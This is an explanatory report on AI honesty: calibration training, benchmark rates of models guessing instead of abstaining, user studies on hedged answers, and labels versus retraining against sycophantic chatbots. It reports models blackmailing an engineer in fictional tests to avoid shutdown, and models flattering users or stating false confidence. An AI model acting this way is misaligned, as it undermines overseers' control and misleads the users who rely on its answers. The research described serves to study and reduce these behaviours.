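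Asking the model to reflect more reduced its calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on familiar questions and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar ones.

This training can succeed only if something in the model distinguishes what it knows from what it is making up. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found such signals in models' internal activity, and the semantic entropy probes described earlier depend on similar signals. Training against known answers may also help with errors that a consistency check misses, such as popular myths, because the model would lose points each time it repeated a myth and could learn to be less sure about similar claims.

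The experiment used a small model and questions with short answers that software could mark. Nobody can mark advice about a career change as simply right or wrong, so rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately is harder for such advice. Even a well-calibrated estimate, such as 70% confidence, helps only if users respond sensibly to it.

### How often current models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions about law, health, software engineering and other subjects. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining or answering in part. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

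Leading models differ widely on this measure. The figure below for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
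| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A strong model can evidently abstain most of the time when it doesn't know. When Gemini 4 Carbon came out, it had the best overall score on the test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so its low guessing rate didn't come from knowing little. The rate depends on the model's settings, however, and was only 4% at medium effort, where the model reasons for less time. Damani and colleagues cite earlier research in which deeper reasoning made some models more overconfident, which may explain why the rate was higher when the model reasoned for longer.

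The guessing rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 67, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of them. Those wrong answers are about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, and that share is its guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%. The next table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented model that knows little but is cautious.

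| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Abstained or answered in part | 9 | 74 |
| Guessing rate | 57% | 8% |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 13% | 23% |

The cautious model's guessing rate is far lower, but users have more reason to doubt its full answers. The guessing rate describes a model's behavior on questions it can't answer correctly, so someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the figures in the last row.

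Different measures called "hallucination rate" can produce very different numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, at 51% in September. Fortune reported that OpenAI's launch announcement gave 4.2% for the same model, and that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% the same day. A rate calculated only from questions a model failed to answer correctly will be much higher than one that also includes questions it answered correctly, so both figures are hard to interpret without their definitions.

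The test also covers only factual recall. A model that readily says it doesn't know a date may still praise a bad business plan or fail to report that a file is missing.

Models have been improving on the test. When the firm introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from its predecessor's 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% isn't necessarily a step backward, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

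Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize errors in mainstream tests has also made some headway. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a test that subtracts one point for each error among the nine behind the firm's main ranking of models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so Google benefited in a widely watched comparison from having a model that guesses less. But the test still rewards any guess with a better than 50% chance of being right, which is too low a standard for a question about a drug dose.

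### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

These aims are sensible, but they don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. Every penalty above zero in the earlier scoring table is consistent with OpenAI's ranking, yet a model that is 60% sure should answer under some of those penalties and abstain under others. Instructing a model to be calibrated doesn't settle this either, because even a perfectly calibrated model needs a confidence threshold for answering.

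No single confidence threshold for answering would suit every request. Artificial Analysis points out that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, where the user can run the code to check it. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 90% sure would be a poor programming assistant.

A developer who writes down a principle still has to train the model to follow it, and that training has to work in conversations that nobody anticipated.

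### How far training carries over

Some of the evidence on this question comes from research on a different problem. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of Claude.

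The researchers first tried the obvious method, training the model on dilemmas resembling the test. This improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits. They then trained it on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Although the model faced no temptation itself in these conversations, its misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. According to a summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved test results as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The advice also led to better results in a broader assessment.

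Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught the model to reason about ethics, while the dilemmas taught it only the right answers. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, they report that this training cut misbehavior to less than a third of its earlier level, although the material was unrelated to the test.

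In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a specification like those described above, then on examples of good behavior. They found that two models trained on identical examples could learn different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications.

If the same holds for admitting ignorance, a developer should do more than train a model to say "I don't know" to thousands of trivia questions. The training material should also explain why invented answers harm people and show the model being candid in many different situations. These experiments didn't test that, and the result may not carry over, because in the ethical dilemmas the model had all the information it needed to behave well. To admit ignorance, a model also has to recognize that it is ignorant, and understanding why honesty matters won't give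 it that ability.

Results from training models to admit their limits have been less encouraging. The calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to report missing images, but this behavior may not have carried over fully to other kinds of picture.

Training can also carry over in ways the developer doesn't want. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which later appeared in Nature, describes an attempt to change only a model's tone. The researchers prepared warmer versions of ordinary answers, which had to acknowledge the user's feelings, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend while keeping every fact unchanged and adding very little length.

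Models trained on these friendlier answers made more factual errors and agreed more often with users who were wrong. The models weren't simply copying mistakes, because the rules had kept new errors out of the training answers. In the human writing that models learn from, people who are comforting someone often soften unwelcome facts or leave them out, so training the models to be friendlier may also have made them more likely to do this.

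When a company makes its chatbot friendlier, the model may lose its trained habit of admitting uncertainty, whereas the wording of a footer warning stays the same. The company therefore has to test the model's accuracy and candor again, even if it meant to change only the tone.

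## Do users respond well when the model itself says it is unsure?

In experiments, people follow hedged answers, which express doubt, less often than confident ones. This improves their decisions if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong and users can consult another source. Otherwise it helps little and can do harm.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. The first group saw answers without hedges. For the second, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me…" For the third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…" Everyone could search the web.

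| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

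First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence, and they raised accuracy by nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, none statistically significant. These results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When the researchers compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal wording produced the larger drop in agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%.

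First-person hedges may have made people warier of the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the group that saw first-person hedges on other answers answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. By contrast, labeling some false news headlines made the unlabeled ones seem safer to believe.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped, partly because they led people to look for information elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. The AI was also so unreliable that almost any reason to ignore it would have improved people's scores, and the people without access to it scored highest.

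Most chatbots are right far more often than this one, so it matters more if a hedge makes people doubt a correct answer. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from about 93% to 89%, and when it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from about 44% to 52%. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to an AI that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly.

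| Which answers carry a hedge | Users' correct answers, first-person wording | Users' correct answers, impersonal wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 |
| All 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Only the 10 wrong ones | 89 | 90 |

This rough calculation suggests that hedging every answer would leave users of a good model worse off than hedging none. But the estimates behind it are imprecise, and people might take a rare hedge more seriously than a frequent one.

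First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), and one of them complained that it was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't have this effect. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a similar result from a word game, in which players were more satisfied with plain advice from a GPT model than with the same kind of advice plus hedges or expressions of certainty.

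### What people hear when there is no hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities along with the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply sounded certain ("I'm certain it's…") or was plain ("The answer is…"), and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged.

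The participants never saw the answers themselves, so they had little except the wording to judge by. Still, the result suggests that a model that states something plainly and leaves out its doubts gives people much the same impression as one that claims to be sure.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's own uncertainty gets lost this way. They took the probability that a model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see, as the model's confidence. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared the two in two ways:

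- The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its real accuracy and how closely people's estimates do. People's estimates were much further off, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high.
- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and the people tell right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a 75% to 78% chance of getting a higher confidence from the model than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the participants the chance was only 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

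The models therefore had useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation as if they were unsure, somewhat sure or sure. They then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Both gaps were considerably narrower in these ratings. This method simulates a model that words its answers according to its confidence, but no participant used such a model throughout.

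People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have treated length itself as a sign of knowledge.

Better judgment of the model did not lead to more accurate answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, using their own knowledge and the model's explanation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. Even in the selection with matched wording, their answers were no more accurate. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with, whereas the people in the medical experiment could search the web. A hedge about a drug dose is much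 more useful to someone who can call a pharmacist, and the model could make it more useful still by suggesting that.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so both gaps may well be a different size now. The findings about readers should last longer, because the researchers controlled the wording and length of what people read. The tendency to take a plain answer as a confident one, or to trust a long explanation more, therefore comes from the readers and not from a particular model, though it could change as people gain experience with chatbots.

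Readers' preferences may also explain why models hedge so little. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, which is software that scores answers during training in place of human raters. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers that claimed certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. The people whose ratings were used to train the reward model had also chosen hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. A developer who trains on such ratings will teach a model to leave out the words that make users check its answers.

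### Misplaced hedges and misplaced confidence

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on where hedges are placed. In the study's task, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the pattern, so "the pink piece" may describe several of them. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of this task and asked them to judge whether the AI had picked the right piece.

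When people saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong choices. With these additions, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

Those hedges came from researchers who knew the answers. In another version, the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance in this task. People deferred to these hedges too, but their decisions did not improve, and Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. Models therefore need training that makes their stated confidence more accurate before they are trained to hedge more.

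Models can express confidence in wrong answers or doubt about right ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the two errors in a game of 50 rounds, with 25 new players for each version. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen well.

When the AI always sounded sure of right answers and unsure of wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In a second version, the AI hedged on five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds and 98% once the wording became accurate. In a third version, the AI sounded certain of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterward. They also began to rely on hedged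 answers slightly more often, as if they had stopped believing the AI's wording.

False confidence did more lasting damage than false doubt in the game. But the game probably understated the harm of false doubt, because players lost no points for looking up an answer, while real users lose time. Real users also rarely get feedback after every answer, so they would take longer to learn how far to trust a model's hedges, if they learned at all.

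### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Some developers hope that fuller answers will let users spot errors themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered obscure factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

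| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, participants agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed.

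Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, which fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding about length. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a chatbot that cites weaker pages would help its users less. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of quality.

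Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction, though this finding rests on only three examples, all easy to spot. Kim and colleagues suggest that products could highlight inconsistencies, much as others have tried highlighting uncertain words.

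Newer models write more coherent explanations, so readers can rely less on incoherence as a clue that an answer is wrong. They then depend more on the model to say when it is unsure.

### Friendly answers and polite ones

Tone can affect how readers treat an error even when the facts stay the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was initially wrong on half of them. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got one that gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic together. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded what they opened.

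When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would agree with it were about twice as high if its style was warm. Warmth seems to have had a similar effect on agreement with right answers, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. It may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. With four options to choose from, a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one.

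Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question or the tone. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. A hedge meant to prompt checking may be unnecessary for the first group and ineffective for the second.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, seem at first to have found the opposite, but students were barely better at telling right answers from wrong with a polite chatbot than with a neutral one. On the researchers' own measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.80 with the polite chatbot and 0.79 with the neutral one. The 120 students took a 30-question quiz with a chatbot that was wrong on nine questions. Those with the polite chatbot accepted fewer wrong answers and almost the same share of right ones. The researchers report that students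 accepted wrong answers at a rate of 20% with the polite chatbot and 25% with the neutral one, but the quiz scores add up only if these are shares of all 30 questions. That would mean students accepted about 67% of the nine wrong answers from the polite chatbot and 83% from the neutral one.

The results are compatible because the "polite" answers weren't friendly. They read like an encyclopedia with phrases such as "With respect" added. One false answer, about who designed Hearst Castle in California, ended with the statement that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry", which is close to a hedge. Students also found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, so the odd phrasing may have made them read more carefully. Pak and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a novelty effect, in which case it would fade.

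Tone may also influence how much people check a chatbot's answers. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people searched for health information with one of two chatbot characters that differed in warmth and formality. The character appeared to affect how often people used source pages, but with so few participants, the result needs testing in larger studies.

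### If every answer carries a hedge

A company worried about errors could train its model to express doubt in every answer. Those statements would work much like a fixed warning at the bottom of the page, and many users would probably learn to skip them.

No experiment seems to have tested this over weeks of use. The medical experiment took about twenty minutes. In the 50-round game, players who saw only accurate hedges paid more attention to them over time, and the share of hedged answers they relied on fell from 7% to about 1%. Repetition alone didn't make these players ignore the hedges, presumably because every hedge was justified. Browser warnings about malware also held people's attention, perhaps for the same reason.

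According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. The paper also cites evidence that advisers can seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. Users can notice such a contrast when a model answers confidently about the capital of France but says it is unsure about a rare drug interaction.

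The effects of tone can also wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first enjoyed an AI that tried to build a relationship with them, but they liked it less over the course of a month. The study measured how much people liked the AI, so it can't show whether they became less likely to believe its mistakes.

Constant hedging might change what people think a hedge means. In the medical experiment, most participants who saw hedges took them as a sign that the AI couldn't answer that question. A few thought it was avoiding liability, or that its makers had forbidden it to give medical advice. Someone who sees "I'm not sure" on every answer has good reason to believe such explanations and ignore the hedge. A specific hedge, such as "I'm confident about the drug, but not about the dose for a child under two",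 is harder to dismiss as legal boilerplate, and it shows the user what to check.

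## Is it better to warn about a flattering model or to change the model?

When people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot, changing its behavior clearly affects whether they think they were right. A label warning that the chatbot may flatter them lowers their trust in it but has at most a small effect on that belief. The two approaches were tested in separate experiments with nearly the same design, so sycophancy offers the closest available comparison between them. However, other research has found that a warning worked well against another kind of influence, and that flattering advice can be better than none.

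### A flattering adviser and a critical one

In a paper published in Science in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked about leaving trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

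The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. The researchers created the two versions with instructions, not by retraining a model. The experiment therefore shows how a change in behavior affects users, but not whether a company can reliably train that change into a model.

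People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior was half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined being in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

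The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as mild approval, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guiltier. Cheng and colleagues also chose ambiguous situations for the live conversations, so someone who didn't want to apologize wasn't necessarily mistaken. The imagined quarrels are clearer on this point, because Reddit's readers had already blamed the person whose role the participant took.

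One of the experiments with imagined quarrels came close to testing a warning label. The researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the flattery affected their judgment about as much either way.

### Labeling the flattery

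*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* used the same procedure to test actual labels. All 2,610 participants discussed a conflict for eight turns with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

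- The first disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, as some lawmakers have proposed requiring.
- The second added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The third also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

A useful label would make people less sure they were right and more willing to repair the conflict. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

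| Banner | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure only | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Warning about flattery | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Warning about flattery and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment didn't establish that any label helped, but it didn't rule out a small benefit either. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and that they would rule it out only if the interval stopped short of it. By this test, they could rule out a benefit of that size for the strongest label on willingness to repair, but not for either explicit warning on belief in being right.

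The width of Cheng and colleagues' confidence intervals suggests that their flattering and critical chatbots differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in their effect on people's belief that they were right. The strongest label's most likely effect is about a seventh of that, and its largest plausible effect is about a third. The advantage of changing the model is less certain for willingness to repair, where the two chatbots differed by only about 0.25 standard deviations and the interval for the second banner reaches 0.17.

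This comparison is rough because the label experiment didn't include a non-sycophantic chatbot. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a flattering model, the same model with a label, or a franker model. But other work on labels supports the same conclusion. The label paper cites research in which warnings failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Ye, Kraut and Rathje give a similar conclusion in their title, *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*.

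The explicit labels did lower people's trust in the chatbot, their perception of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. If people then used the chatbot less, they would receive less flattery, a benefit that researchers can't measure in a single conversation.

However, the labels didn't significantly change how understood, validated or cared for people felt. The researchers suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, while a label affects only people's deliberate opinion of the chatbot. Users may also accept that flattery sways other people but doubt that it sways them.

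*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar gap between people's opinions of AI summaries and the summaries' influence on them. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. Such people are already skeptical, so a warning that encourages skepticism would add little. They might learn more from seeing afterward how much the AI had influenced them.

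### A warning that reduced persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade people, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the shift in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for didn't significantly add to the effect.

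These warnings had the opposite effects from the sycophancy labels, reducing the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering people's trust in AI. One likely reason is that the chatbot argued against nearly everyone who had a clear opinion. People can use a warning to justify rejecting an argument they already want to reject, but they have less reason to look for a flaw in an answer that supports their view. The experiments also differed in topic, wording and timing, so this explanation needs a direct test.

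The two results may also be closer than they look. In absolute terms, the political warnings reduced persuasion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The most likely effect of the strongest sycophancy label on belief in being right is also about 2 points when converted to that scale. But Cheng and colleagues' flattering and critical chatbots differed by about 17 points. The label may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't confirm, while leaving most of the flattery's influence in place.

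The timing of a warning could matter too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative tactics in AI conversations. A warning shown at the moment it was needed made people comply with the chatbot less often, although they didn't report being more aware of the manipulation. A company could try the same with flattery if it had a way to detect it.

### Why a rational user can still be misled

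*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe false and outlandish things during long chatbot conversations. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued. The researchers built a mathematical model to test whether a perfectly rational user would do better.

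In the model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% chance. The user and chatbot then talk for 100 rounds:

1. The user voices one of the claims. The more strongly the user believes a claim, the more often they voice it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
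3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial round it chooses at random. In a flattering round it reports whatever best supports the claim the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each time a fact supports it. If 12 more facts support the claim than oppose it, the odds rise from even to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99% confident. The researchers call this level of confidence in a false claim a catastrophic spiral. Flattery makes spirals more likely because a user who leans toward the false claim voices it more often and so receives more support for it. When the chatbot flattered in every round, half of the users who assumed it was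 impartial became convinced of the false claim.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts makes spirals rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because a flattering chatbot can still choose true facts that support a false claim. If it has two true facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one supports the false claim, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a warned user, who knows how the chatbot flatters but not how often. This user has to work out both how far to trust the chatbot and which claim is true. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At those levels, a run of supportive answers could mean that the chatbot is flattering the user or that the user is right. When the chatbot flattered more often,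 the pattern was easier to recognize and spirals declined. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, because selection is harder to detect.

The simulation shows that a user can be misled without being careless, and that telling people about sycophancy can be worthwhile even if it doesn't fully protect them. It uses simplified numbers, and its user can't ask a doctor or read a newspaper, so it doesn't show how often real people develop delusions.

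### When flattering advice still helps

People sometimes make better decisions with a flattering chatbot than without one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how to forecast the stock market and how much to give to somebody else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

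The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are small, but 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

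Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the facts and counterarguments in the chatbot's answers and, on average, allow for its bias. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. Users may therefore learn from experience some of what a warning is meant to teach, at least for decisions like these.

This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical one. A flattering adviser can be better than no adviser but worse than a frank one. Deciding how to invest also puts less of a person's self-image at stake than deciding whether to apologize. People with different values have no particular reason to agree about how much to give away, so convergence isn't always an improvement.

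The studies also measured different behavior. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers apply the word "sycophancy" to everything from agreeing with a false claim to withholding criticism. Much may depend on whether a flattering answer still contains something that could change the user's mind. In the number-rule task from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the chatbot's examples rarely contained anything that could change the user's mind.

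### Retraining a model to consider the other person

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used that idea to retrain models. Suppose a user asks whether it would be all right to have an AI write their reviews of conference papers because they are busy. The method works as follows:

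1. A copy of the model lists people whom the advice could affect, such as the papers' authors, the conference organizer in charge of the reviews and the user's partner.
2. The model writes several possible answers, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The copy judges whether each person, including the user, would find each answer acceptable.
4. Training makes the model favor answers that everyone accepts over answers that at least one person rejects.

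The method needs no human ratings, which matters because human raters may reward flattery. The table shows test results for open models (lower is better).

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Took the side of a poster whom Reddit readers had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both people when each told their side of the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |
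| Gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates on general advice | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These are large improvements, although the retrained models still sided with about a third of the posters whom readers had blamed. The researchers trained the models separately for each test, on material similar to the test's, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of conversation. They also measured only the models' answers, not what users did after reading them. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that users would respond, but these figures don't show how large the effect would be.

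As a side effect of retraining, some models began to answer as if they were the injured party and described their own hurt feelings. Another round of training fixed this. A more serious risk is that a model may learn to resist users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if it stops responding to good reasons to change its answer. Developers therefore have to test whether a less flattering model still accepts valid corrections.

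### The cost of being frank

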